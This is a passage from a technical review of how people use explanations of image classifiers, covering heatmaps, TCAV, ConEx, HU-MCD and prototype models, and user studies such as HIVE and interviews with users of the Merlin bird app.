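An average near 50% could mean that the workers were guessing, or that the heatmaps misled them about as often as they helped. Misleading heatmaps seem to have been at least part of the problem. Whenever one heatmap method conveyed the right source, the other failed to. For cabs and the 0% network, workers rated the caption as more important even though the network was using the picture. The experiment is good evidence that heatmaps can fail at this task. It is weak evidence of how often they fail, because it covered only twelve combinations of class, method and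 network, and the 52% could easily have been different with other classes or heatmap methods.

### How TCAV scores a concept

TCAV gives a number for how a concept affects a class. To test whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, a user collects pictures of striped things and random pictures. Kim and colleagues used 30 to 500 pictures per concept. The software runs all the pictures through the network and records the activations at one layer, a long list of numbers for each picture. It then trains a linear classifier on these activations to separate the striped pictures from the random ones. The classifier's weights form the concept vector, $v_C$, which points from "not striped" towards "striped" in the space of activations.

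Next, the software takes each zebra photograph $x$ and asks whether the zebra score would rise if its activations $a(x)$ moved slightly in that direction. This is the directional derivative, the gradient of the class score $h_k$ multiplied by the concept vector:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The TCAV score is the share of the class's photographs, $X_k$, for which the derivative is positive:

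$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{\left|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}\right|}{|X_k|}$$

Suppose there are only two activations and the concept vector is (0.8, 0.6). For a photograph with gradient (2, −1), the derivative is 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, so it counts towards the score. For one with gradient (0.5, −1), the derivative is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it does not count. If 90 out of 100 zebra photographs count, the score is 0.9.

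The score ignores the size of the derivative, so a photograph with a derivative of 0.01 counts as much as one with 1.0. A score of 0.9 means that more "stripiness" would raise the zebra score in nearly every photograph, but possibly by very little. Because almost any direction will get some score, Kim and colleagues apply a significance test that compares the concept's scores with those of vectors built from random pictures. In one layer, this test removed "dotted", which had scored highly for zebras.

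### Who saw the TCAV scores

In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely tracked the source each network relied on. But the researchers made that comparison themselves, using the accuracy test on photographs without captions, and the 50 workers saw only heatmaps. The paper mentions one outside reader of TCAV scores, a doctor who reviewed results for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The scores showed that the network gave weight to a type of aneurysm when assigning the "mild" grade, although that sign belongs to a higher grade. The network also often overgraded mild cases. The doctor said she would like to tell it to give the sign less weight. This anecdote is encouraging about the scores' usefulness, but it involves one person and no comparison with a heatmap.

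The review by Yeh and colleagues describes the caption experiment differently from the original paper. It reports that users given TCAV scores were "almost always able to predict the correct model source", but the original paper describes no such condition. Kim is an author of both works, so the review may draw on an unpublished test. The review also reports 52% of users where the original reports 52% of judgements. It describes one network as relying on the text and the other on the picture, whereas both relied on the picture for cabs.

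Even if workers had seen TCAV scores and done almost perfectly, the result would have meant little, because the scores for this experiment are labelled "image" and "caption" and a worker would only have to say which number was higher. A fairer comparison would add up the heat on the caption and on the rest of each photograph, average each total over many photographs, and show workers those two averages instead of heatmaps.

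*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, a later study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), did show people TCAV scores. The researchers planted a signal, such as a text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background, in the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images switched the network's prediction to that class for more than 85% of them. They then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and asked them to say on a 5-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or no explanation. The researchers warned only some of them that the network might rely on a planted signal.

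None of the explanations helped participants who had received no warning. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV helped, and only when the signal was visible, which the blur was not. TCAV therefore had an advantage over heatmaps in a test where people saw both kinds of explanation. This advantage depends on someone already suspecting the problem, because TCAV can score only concepts for which a user has collected examples. Heatmaps don't require that suspicion in principle, but Adebayo and colleagues found that they could also highlight the planted signal in networks that did not use it.

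The heatmaps may still have contained information that people missed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) describes a similar test in which a trained classifier, instead of a person, had to tell from the explanations alone whether a network relied on a planted signal. The classifier did very well with heatmaps and with influential training images, and worst with extracted concepts. It could even succeed with heatmaps of ordinary images that lacked the signal, where a person would see nothing unusual. So people fail partly because they can't read everything a heatmap contains, and the ranking of explanation methods can reverse when a classifier reads the explanations instead.

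### Predicting the network's answer

The planted-signal studies examine one suspicious feature at a time. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested whether heatmaps help people anticipate a network's behaviour more generally. The 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, predicted whether the network would detect a cat in seven new photographs and a horse in seven others, and received a bonus for each correct answer. With each photograph, they saw 12 similar training images and the network's output for them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these 12 images.

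The heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the class score backwards through the network's layers to the pixels. Participants who saw the heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the network's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for those who did not (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one answer in 14. Always answering "yes" would have scored higher, at 71%, because the network assigned the label in ten of the 14 photographs (six correctly and four incorrectly). Participants could have noticed this tendency in the examples, where the network had assigned the label in nine of every 12.

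The participants seem to have expected the network to be right more often than it was. They predicted a correct answer 67% of the time, but the network was correct on only 43% of these deliberately difficult photographs. Across all groups, they predicted 79% of its correct detections but only 47% of its false alarms and 37% of its misses. The heatmaps also made no difference to their confidence.

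The heatmaps had a much larger effect on which features participants said the network was sensitive to. The researchers divided these into features that a heatmap could highlight, such as legs or ears, and general properties, such as lighting or background. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the listed features were of the first kind, compared with 54.6% without. Alqaraawi and colleagues conclude that heatmaps helped people learn about specific features. That conclusion may be too strong, because the study did not check whether the network depended on those features. Participants with heatmaps also mentioned general properties less, which could have done harm if contrast or lighting mattered.

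A user who knows that a horse's legs matter in one picture doesn't know how much the score would fall if grass hid the legs in another. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest adding a measure that covers many images, such as TCAV, but they did not test whether it would improve users' predictions.

### Regions that people can recognise

Heatmaps do better on a simpler question, whether the highlighted regions contain what a person would need to recognise the scene. In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues took 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields, and blacked out all but 5% of each. They chose the visible part in four ways. Two used data from 25 earlier participants, one from eye tracking while they looked at the relevant areas and the other from outlines they drew around the areas they considered most relevant.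 The other two used heatmaps for a trained network, one from Grad-CAM and one from XRAI, which divides the image into segments and then ranks them.

New participants saw a word such as "office", then a fragment, and pressed a key to say whether they matched. In the second and harder experiment, with 24 people, a wrong word always named the most similar alternative, such as "dining room" for an office. They made the following errors:

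| Type of photograph | Gaze | Drawing | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (lighthouse, windmill) | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| Indoor scenes (office, dining room) | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| Landscapes (desert, wheat field) | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |

For indoor scenes, the regions Grad-CAM picked were as informative as those people picked. Grad-CAM tended to select the dishes on a dining table, whereas XRAI selected table legs, the seats of chairs or dark computer screens. For lighthouses and windmills, Grad-CAM often selected the base and missed the top. In a third experiment, 32 people rated how well each fragment showed its category, and the ratings followed much the same pattern. For indoor scenes, they rated Grad-CAM's fragments slightly higher than the human-selected ones, at 7.2 against 6.8 out of 10.

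So a heatmap can be quite plausible without any named concepts, at least in the sense that it highlights regions that mean something to people. Whether it does depends on the method and the kind of picture, even though both methods explained the same network. A study of one heatmap method on one kind of image therefore provides little evidence about heatmaps in general, and this includes the studies in which heatmaps did badly.

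Müller and colleagues say they did not test whether heatmaps are useful. Their participants had to recognise scenes, not reason about the network. The researchers also gave the fragments to the network. For lighthouses and windmills, the correct label was among its top five predictions for 80% of the fragments that people had drawn, 50% of XRAI's and 30% of Grad-CAM's. This is a rough test because mostly black images are unlike anything in the network's training set, but it suggests that a heatmap does not necessarily highlight the region from which the network can best recognise the object.

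### Heatmaps built from concepts

Several methods now try to combine the locations shown in a heatmap with the named concepts of TCAV. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early one, built on LRP. Ordinary LRP adds up everything that contributed to a prediction in one heatmap, while this method sends the score back through one internal channel at a time to make a heatmap for each. It also finds the image patches for which each channel mattered most, so a person can see what the channel responds to. For a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap highlights the head, but the separate heatmaps show that the most relevant feature was a dotted texture on the body. The researchers chose names like "dots" and "red spot" by looking at the patches.

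They also compared the method with ordinary heatmaps by asking 125 people, 25 for each of five methods, to judge whether a black border around an image had affected the network's prediction. Participants did best with the concept version but rated the plain maps from integrated gradients and LRP as the clearest. As in the caption experiment, people's impressions did not reliably show how much they had understood.

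ConEx, which Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, present as a way to make "human-interpretable saliency maps", goes further by starting from words. It requires no retraining and no hand-labelled concepts. For a convolutional network, it works as follows:

1. A language model lists visual attributes for each class. For "golden retriever", the list includes floppy ears, a thick tail and wavy fur.
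2. A segmentation model that accepts text prompts searches the class's images for each attribute and outlines it. ConEx keeps an attribute if it turns up in at least 15% of the images and overlaps sufficiently with the object. For ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, this left 3,602 concepts.
3. For each concept, ConEx averages the network's activations over 100 outlined examples and subtracts the average over 100 examples of other concepts. The difference is the concept vector. TCAV gets its vector from a trained classifier instead, and usually from whole pictures.
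4. For a new image, ConEx combines the network's feature maps as Grad-CAM does, but with weights that come from the concept vector instead of the class score. The result, $M_k$, shows where the network's activations resemble concept $k$.
5. ConEx multiplies $M_k$ by an LRP map, $R_k$, which shows where the relevant channels contributed to the prediction. A region stays bright only if it is bright in both.
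6. Finally, ConEx blanks out the concept's region and records how far the predicted probability falls, from $p$ to $p_{\setminus k}$. The size of the fall sets the concept's weight in the combined heatmap:

$$\text{Heatmap} = \sum_k w_k\, M_k R_k, \qquad \text{where} \quad w_k = \frac{p - p_{\setminus k}}{p}$$

Suppose a network gives "hornbill" a probability of 0.80. Removing the region for "yellow beak" lowers it to 0.20, and removing the region for "black eye" lowers it to 0.72. The concepts' weights are the proportional drops, 0.75 and 0.10. The user sees a heatmap together with the concepts behind it. For vision transformers, ConEx can only show which concepts matter to a class overall, without a map for each image.

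The name "yellow beak" is less well supported than the number. Blanking out the beak removes its colour, shape and outline together, so the fall in probability shows that the region mattered but not that yellowness did. The words also come from a language model's description of a hornbill, so they would sound sensible whatever the network had learned. The filter in step 2 adds to this problem by discarding anything outside the object. ConEx is therefore unlikely to have a concept for branches, even if the network recognises hornbills partly by the branches they sit on. Elisha and colleagues suggest that human-aligned concepts may reduce the influence of spurious correlations, but a post-hoc method leaves the network unchanged, so it is more likely to hide those correlations.

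### What the ConEx participants were asked

Elisha and colleagues tested the concepts with 58 people in a survey of about half an hour. Participants saw an image with one concept highlighted, and five candidate concepts from the same class, each shown as a group of typical examples. They were asked which group matched the highlighted region, and could choose up to three groups or none. They also said which groups they recognised and described each of those in one or two words.

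The study compared ConEx with two earlier post-hoc concept methods. ACE cuts images into segments, groups similar ones and scores each group with TCAV. MCD looks for groups of related directions in the network's activations and displays them as coarse, blocky regions. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, had earlier used almost the same procedure with 41 people to test their own method, HU-MCD, against the same two rivals:

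| Method | Correct matches, ConEx study | Recognisable concepts, ConEx study | Correct matches, HU-MCD study | Recognisable concepts, HU-MCD study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | – | – |
| HU-MCD | – | – | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 31.2% | 50.3% |

ConEx and HU-MCD both clearly did better than the older methods. Choosing one group at random would be right 20% of the time, and choosing three would be right more often if any choice that included the right group counted as correct. ConEx scored two points higher than HU-MCD in the table, but this doesn't show that it is better, because ACE's score differs by almost 16 points between the two studies.

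People also described ConEx concepts more consistently. The researchers turned the descriptions into word vectors, which represent meaning as numbers, and measured how similar they were. Different people's descriptions of the same concept had a similarity of 0.52 for ConEx, 0.47 for MCD and 0.41 for ACE. Descriptions of different concepts within a class had a similarity of 0.28 for ConEx, 0.39 for MCD and 0.34 for ACE, so people could tell ConEx concepts apart more easily.

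Elisha and colleagues report an odd p-value of 0.028 for the 24-point gap in correct matches between ACE and MCD. Grobrügge and colleagues report 0.029 for a 12-point gap in a smaller sample, and a gap twice as large with more participants should normally give a much smaller p-value, so there may be a reporting error. ConEx's lead over both methods is large enough that this probably doesn't affect the main result.

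The matching task shows that people can recognise the concepts and tell them apart. It does not test whether people would give those concepts as reasons, or whether the concepts help them understand the network. In a second test, which had no comparison method, participants rated the concept lists for ten classes on a 10-point scale, giving 8.3 for clarity, 7.9 for meaningfulness and 8.5 for fit with the class. A list of a golden retriever's features would presumably get high ratings even if nobody had run the network, because a language model wrote it to describe golden retrievers.

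No published study with human participants has compared ConEx or HU-MCD with plain heatmaps. Elisha and colleagues compare ConEx with plain heatmaps using only automated measures, including several tests of faithfulness, on which ConEx generally scored better. The measure closest to plausibility is overlap with human-drawn outlines of the object. On a standard ResNet50 network, ConEx scored 0.76 out of 1, well above Grad-CAM's 0.58 but only slightly above the 0.75 of the best plain heatmap method. ConEx had an advantage on this measure because it selects concepts partly by how well they cover the object.

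HU-MCD and ConEx get their concepts from different sources. HU-MCD divides images into segments without using words, then groups the segments by how the network represents them. People can name the groups afterwards. For "tailed frog", one group consisted of human hands, presumably because people often hold frogs for photographs. ConEx would probably miss this group, since few descriptions of a frog mention a hand and ConEx's filter removes things outside the animal. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore accept some concepts that nobody would give as a reason for calling something a frog, but these may be the ones a user most needs to see.

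### Same network, different explanation

TCAV, concept relevance propagation, ConEx and HU-MCD all explain a network without changing it. If people understand more from one of them than from a heatmap of the same network, the improvement must come from the form of the explanation. Two of the studies made this comparison with people. Adebayo and colleagues found an advantage for TCAV under narrow conditions, and Achtibat and colleagues found one for heatmaps separated by concept. Both tasks involved spotting a network's reliance on one particular feature, so the results are weak evidence about everyday use. But they suggest that concepts can help people even when the model is not interpretable by design. It is therefore fairer to compare a concept bottleneck model with a method like ConEx, which supplies named concepts for an ordinary network, than with Grad-CAM.

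## Heatmaps and prototypes tested on the same bird images

Researchers have to give people the same tasks with by-design and post-hoc explanations to test whether designing a model for interpretability helps them. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) did this in *HIVE*, in 19 studies with 950 crowd workers. (This is a different Kim from the one who introduced TCAV.) The studies compared Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, with BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, which are interpretable by design.

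None of the four methods tested in HIVE names its features. BagNet produces heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use prototypes, which are patches of training images that a model compares with parts of a new image. A prototype may show a striped chest, but nobody has labelled it "striped chest". HIVE therefore tests the effect of model design more than that of human concepts.

### How the three by-design models decide

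BagNet adds up the evidence from small image patches for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. A user who could add up the heatmaps by eye would reach the same answer as the model.

ProtoPNet compares patches. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on models of this type, describe how it works:

1. A convolutional network turns the photograph into a grid, with a list of numbers $z_{hw}$ at each position.
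2. The model compares every position with each prototype $p_k$, a learned list of the same length, and keeps the best match in the image.
3. For each class $c$, it multiplies the best similarities by learned weights $w_{ck}$ and adds them up.

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, \max_{h,w}\ \text{sim}(z_{hw},\, p_k)$$

Suppose Savannah sparrow has two prototypes with best similarities of 3.0 and 1.5 and weights of 1.0 and 0.8. Its score is (3.0 × 1.0) + (1.5 × 0.8) = 4.2. If Le Conte's sparrow scores 3.0, the model outputs Savannah sparrow. One stage of training replaces each prototype's numbers with those of the nearest patch in the training images, so the software can show users a real picture for each prototype. The bird model learns ten prototypes for each of 200 species.

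ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, the model checks whether the node's prototype is similar enough to some part of the image to count as present, and branches accordingly until it reaches a species. The tree in HIVE had 511 nodes, and a prediction could take up to ten decisions.

### What the participants saw

Each study tested one method on one task with 50 people. All four methods classified photographs from the bird collection that Koh and colleagues used, and the two heatmap methods also classified ImageNet photographs. The researchers hid the names of the predicted and true classes so that participants could not judge a prediction from what they knew about the species. They chose birds for a similar reason, since few crowd workers can tell 200 species apart. A control group with neither names nor explanations would have had no basis for judging the predictions,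 so the results have to be compared with guessing.

A full ProtoPNet explanation contains ten matches, each with a heatmap, a similarity score and a weight. Kim, Meister and colleagues removed the numbers and heatmaps, shuffled the matches, and asked participants to rate how similar the two patches in each pair looked. For ProtoTree, the researchers showed the model's path up to the last two decisions, which participants then made themselves to arrive at one of four species.

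Pilot studies had shown that the full ProtoTree explanation overwhelmed people. Even after the cuts, the ProtoPNet studies took 13.6 minutes on average, compared with 6.9 minutes for the Grad-CAM studies. But the cuts also removed the scores and weights people need to follow the sum that produced the label, which is much of what a model that is interpretable by design is supposed to offer.

### Choosing among four species

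The main test was the distinction task. Participants saw a photograph with explanations for four species and picked the species they thought was correct. If the model had classified the bird correctly, the four species were its top four candidates. Otherwise, they were its top three candidates and the true species. Participants who saw heatmaps also said which species they thought the model had chosen.

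| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the true species when the model was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the true species when the model was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Picked the model's answer when it was right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
| Picked the model's answer when it was wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

Guessing would give 25% in every row. Individual scores varied so much that a gap of less than about 12 points between two methods could easily be due to chance.

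Grad-CAM's clear lead in the top row overstates how much it helped. When the model is right, it favours the true species, so participants can succeed just by picking the strongest heatmap. When the model is wrong, that strategy fails, and the Grad-CAM participants did about as well as if they had guessed. Across both kinds of photograph, they were right 48.8% of the time, while someone who always picked the model's favourite would have been right 50% of the time. The heatmaps seem to have helped people see which species the model favoured, but not judge whether it was right. The same could be true of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, because the researchers tested them only on photographs that the models had classified correctly.

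BagNet always predicts the species whose heatmap has the largest total, yet participants often failed to identify that species. Kim, Meister and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps for the highest-scoring species look too similar. An explanation can therefore show exactly how the scores add up and still be hard to read.

BagNet and Grad-CAM are also the only pair in HIVE with nearly the same explanation format but different designs. BagNet, the by-design model, did worse than Grad-CAM when the prediction was right, both on birds and on ImageNet (38.4% against 51.2%). But the networks also differed in accuracy. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, BagNet classified 74.2% of bird photographs correctly, against 81.0% for the network behind the Grad-CAM heatmaps. ProtoPNet reached 79.9% and ProtoTree 81.7%.

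ProtoPNet's 54.5% may overstate how much the prototypes helped. Its explanations included the training photographs that the prototypes came from, so participants could ignore the patches and compare whole birds. The Grad-CAM participants had no such photographs in this task and still did better. The ProtoPNet result also comes from only four photographs per person, compared with ten for the other methods.

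The 33.8% for ProtoTree is what we would expect if people got each of their two decisions right about 58% of the time, when chance is 50%. They had little trouble with decision trees in general, scoring 86.5% on questions about a simple example, so the difficulty was probably in judging whether a prototype was present in the photograph.

### Judging a single prediction

In the agreement task, participants saw the explanation for one prediction and said how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. Half the predictions were right. The table shows how often participants leaned towards "right".

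| | Believed right predictions | Believed wrong predictions | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| Grad-CAM with example photographs | 83.2% | 63.2% | 20.0 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| BagNet with example photographs | 83.6% | 55.6% | 28.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

With every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. ProtoPNet now looks better than Grad-CAM, since participants using it believed fewer wrong predictions and about as many right ones. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on the task.

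The example photographs may explain this reversal. Prototype explanations come with photographs of the predicted species, so Kim, Meister and colleagues repeated the heatmap studies with three such photographs beside each heatmap. Grad-CAM's difference rose to 20.0 points, about the same as ProtoPNet's 19.6. ProtoPNet's advantage could therefore come entirely from showing people what the predicted species looks like, which any post-hoc method could also do.

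Of the two heatmap methods, BagNet had the larger difference on the bird images, but on ImageNet without example photographs, the difference was 15.6 points for Grad-CAM and 1.6 for BagNet.

The location of a heatmap's hottest point was little help in spotting errors. For the predicted species, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the bird in 92% of correctly classified photographs, but also in 83% of misclassified ones. Participants' confidence was almost unrelated to how well a heatmap covered the object.

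People still valued explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would choose it for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving. They rated their own understanding of the methods between "fair" and "good", and tended to lower the rating after seeing their scores.

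### Whether people and models see the same similarities

Prototype models explain a decision by pairing part of the image with a training-image patch that they score as similar. If people judge similarity the same way, these pairs should also look similar to them. HIVE tested this by comparing participants' similarity ratings with the models' scores.

For ProtoTree, the correlation was almost zero, at 0.06. This could be partly because the scores varied little. In an example from HIVE that Elhadri and colleagues reproduce, ProtoTree gives scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to pairs that may look quite different to a person. If most of the scores fell in such a narrow range, the correlation would be low even if the model's scores partly matched people's judgments.

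For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in the distinction task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the agreement task (p = 0.12), and neither was statistically significant. These p-values are consistent with only ten data points, which are probably the ten places in the model's ranking of its matches, with 1 as the closest. If so, a negative correlation means that people and the model agree, and −0.52 would hint at agreement. With ten points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to be significant, so the ProtoPNet result is inconclusive. The evidence for a gap between human and model perception comes mainly from ProtoTree.

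In the ProtoPNet studies, participants generally chose the species whose prototypes looked to them most like the bird, as the model does. They gave an average similarity rating of 2.9 out of 4 to the prototypes of species they accepted and about 2.0 to those of species they rejected. However, they may have differed from the model in what they judged to be similar.

Elhadri and colleagues point out that a similarity score doesn't show whether the match depends on colour, shape or texture. The score may not even depend on the patch. When Tomczyk and colleagues used a flat colour to cover the regions ProtoPNet had matched, the model still gave them 84% of the original evidence on average, presumably because the features at those positions also carried information from the rest of the picture. They used a version built on a vision transformer, whereas HIVE used a convolutional network, so the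 figure may not apply to HIVE's model. But people comparing two patches can't see information that comes from outside them.

Even if people agreed with the model about similarity, that would not be enough to make its decisions understandable. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), which criticises HIVE's design and proposes another human test, gives the example of a model that reaches the right label through unrelated prototypes, so a person could understand every match and still not see why they lead to that label.

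### Tests of newer prototype models

Elhadri and colleagues describe the gap in similarity judgements as unresolved. The user study in *DisParQ*, which borrowed from HIVE, gives some reason for optimism. Its 120 participants looked for prototypes from DisParQ and from PIP-Net, a successor to ProtoPNet, among four regions of a new image. On birds, they found the right region 65.0% of the time for DisParQ and 63.6% for PIP-Net, compared with at most 25% by guessing. People can therefore often see what these models match, at least when several example patches illustrate each prototype. But participants may have needed only to tell a wing from a beak, which is easier than judging degrees of similarity as HIVE's participants did.

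The pilot study by Tomczyk and colleagues used both of HIVE's tasks. In the agreement task, participants who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 64.6% of the time, averaged over the model's correct and incorrect predictions, compared with 51% to 55% for the three part-based models. Grad-CAM participants in HIVE averaged only 52.6% on birds. In the distinction task, however, Grad-CAM participants did worse than in HIVE, picking the true species 49.0% of the time when the model was right, compared with 71.2%.

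Both studies used Grad-CAM on the same collection of bird images, so these variations in the results probably reflect differences in the networks, photographs and presentation, as well as the pilot's small size. Neither study supports a general ranking of heatmaps and prototypes.

Even less evidence comes from people who might use such models at work. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models in medical imaging, found only two studies that tested the explanations with people. One had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. In the other, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images.

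Researchers could separate the effect of prototypes from the effect of design by computing prototypes for an ordinary network. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, present a way to do this. An ordinary classifier often ends by averaging its feature maps into a list of numbers $v$ and multiplying the list by a table of weights $A$. EPIC learns an invertible matrix $U$ that remixes the feature maps so that, as far as possible, each one responds to its own kind of image content. It then undoes the remixing in the weights:

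$$A v = (A\,U^{-1})(U v)$$

The two sides are equal, so the network's predictions stay the same. For each remixed feature map, EPIC shows the user the five training images that activate it most and marks where in each image the activation occurs. A study could have one group do HIVE's tasks with EPIC's prototypes for an ordinary network and another group do them with ProtoPNet's prototypes. If both groups saw the same number of example photographs, any remaining difference between them would be much easier to attribute to the design.

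*ProDG* (2026) also creates prototypes for existing networks and tests them with people. In one question, participants chose which of two sets of prototypes better matched an image. One set came from the classes that the network had activated most strongly and the other from random classes. Participants could answer by looking for the set that resembled the image, so a correct choice is weak evidence of how well they understood the network.

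### Prototypes with names

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that combines prototypes, which are unnamed in the HIVE models, with the named concepts of a concept bottleneck model, which normally come without pictures. The model first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair and skin in a portrait, and compares each part with a set of learned prototypes. Each prototype has a picture and a list of named concepts. The parts inherit concepts from the prototypes they match, and the model predicts the label from those concepts alone.

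If $q_j$ is the share of a part's match that goes to prototype $j$, and $\pi_j$ is that prototype's probability for a concept, the part's probability for the concept is

$$p = \sum_j q_j\, \pi_j$$

Suppose a patch of hair matches one prototype with a share of 0.9 and another with a share of 0.1, and the prototypes' probabilities for "blond hair" are 0.95 and 0.05. The patch's probability is (0.9 × 0.95) + (0.1 × 0.05) = 0.86, which the model rounds to "yes". This rounding is meant to prevent leakage, since a yes or no can carry less extra information about the label than a value such as 0.86.

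The user can see all the prototypes in a table, each picture beside its concepts. If the picture for "blond hair" shows a hat, the user can correct the concepts or delete the prototype, and the change applies to every later prediction. An ordinary intervention in a concept bottleneck model corrects only one image at a time. To test such edits, Colamonaco and colleagues trained the model on coloured handwritten digits with some wrong concept labels. Correcting the faulty prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.8% to 97.8%.

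The model also recomputes each prototype's internal numbers from its picture, so a prototype can't contain information that the picture lacks. Halfway through training, it replaces every prototype with the nearest real image part, which keeps the pictures realistic. The added structure reduced accuracy only slightly. On birds, the model classified 63.4% of the photographs correctly, compared with 63.6% for a standard concept bottleneck model in the same experiment. On celebrity faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3%.

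Colamonaco and colleagues report no test with people. They judge the concepts clearly recognisable in the pictures, and their printed examples support this for simple concepts such as digits and hair colour. Users could probably check many rows of the table in the same way, but they would find it harder to check the step before the table, where the model matches each part to a prototype. Training rewards the model for choosing prototypes that look like the part, but it still chooses by comparing lists of numbers, as ProtoPNet does. HIVE's rating task would show whether people also find the matched parts and prototypes similar.

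The bird version would be a poor place to start because the researchers treated the whole photograph as a single part. A prototype for "white throat" is therefore a picture of an entire bird with all its other concepts listed beside it, and the picture does not show that the model looked at the throat.

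## Which explanations people say they prefer

HIVE's participants did well with different methods on different tasks, so their scores don't produce a simple ranking of explanations. Researchers can also ask people which explanations they like, or which ones match how they would explain the same label. Two studies that did this seem to have opposite results. Users of a bird identification app preferred part-based explanations to heatmaps, while trained raters reportedly scored heatmaps above explanations from concept bottleneck models (CBMs).

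### Interviews with users of a bird app

Merlin is a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 of its users for about an hour each. (Kim also led the HIVE study.) The participants ranged from people who knew nothing about birds to working ornithologists, and their knowledge of AI varied just as widely.

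Each participant saw three photographs that Merlin had labelled. One label was correct. Another called a Marsh Wren a House Wren, a mistake that people also make. The third, "Ruby-throated Hummingbird", was a mistake that people would not make. Four explanations accompanied each label:

- **Heatmap:** red colouring over the regions that counted as evidence.
- **Examples:** whole photographs of the predicted species that the model supposedly found most similar.
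- **Concepts:** phrases such as "long beak" and "white body", each with a number for or against the species, and a total.
- **Prototypes:** boxes around parts of the user's photograph, each paired with a similar part from a photograph of the predicted species.

The labels were real, but the researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they designed mock explanations and told the participants they had done so. The study therefore measures reactions to four formats and can't test whether an explanation accurately describes a model. The concept mock-up also represented both CBMs and post-hoc concept methods. Two participants noticed this ambiguity and asked whether the app recognised the concepts first or a separate system produced the list afterwards.

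Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes as their favourite. They said prototypes resembled how birders think and teach, and they liked seeing the relevant parts boxed in the photograph. They complained mostly about clutter and uninformative prototypes, such as feet.

Participants also liked the concepts, largely because birders reason with such features. One experienced birder said, "This is what a person looks for basically when they're identifying a bird." But four participants found the phrases too general and wanted birders' terms such as "wingbars" and "rump". Seven wanted the numbers to be easier to understand, and four found the format overwhelming or unappealing.

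Participants disagreed most about heatmaps, which some found intuitive and others hated. Ten participants called them too coarse or uninformative, often because they highlighted the whole bird. Participants said heatmaps would help more if they picked out a few features, as birders do, so part of the objection was to these particular heatmaps rather than to heatmaps in general. Example photographs were easy to understand, but many participants thought they added little.

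In their abstract, Kim and colleagues report a preference for "part-based explanations", which include both concepts and prototypes. The clear favourite was pairs of image patches without names, though the abstract could easily be read as reporting a preference for named concepts. The researchers do not report how many people put concepts first. Seven participants suggested combining prototypes with another format. For Merlin, the researchers proposed boxing the matched parts and letting users tap a box to see its prototype with a short concept name.

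The participants' goals probably influenced these preferences. Fourteen of them wanted to use explanations to get better at identifying birds themselves. Someone with that goal has good reason to prefer an explanation that points out a white eyebrow over one that colours the whole bird red. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust the label might choose differently. One participant worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong label would teach users something false.

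### Making the mock-ups interactive

Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, a study that Sunnie Kim also worked on, tested mock-ups that users could manipulate. The researchers made heatmap, concept and prototype explanations for bird photographs, and presented each in four ways:

- **Static:** a fixed picture or chart.
- **Filtering:** a slider that hides or reveals parts according to their importance.
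- **Overlays:** extra information that appears when the user points at something. On heatmaps and prototypes, it names the bird part. On concept charts, it puts a dot on the photograph where the concept appears.
- **Counterfactuals:** six menus that change the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, after which the explanation and label may change too.

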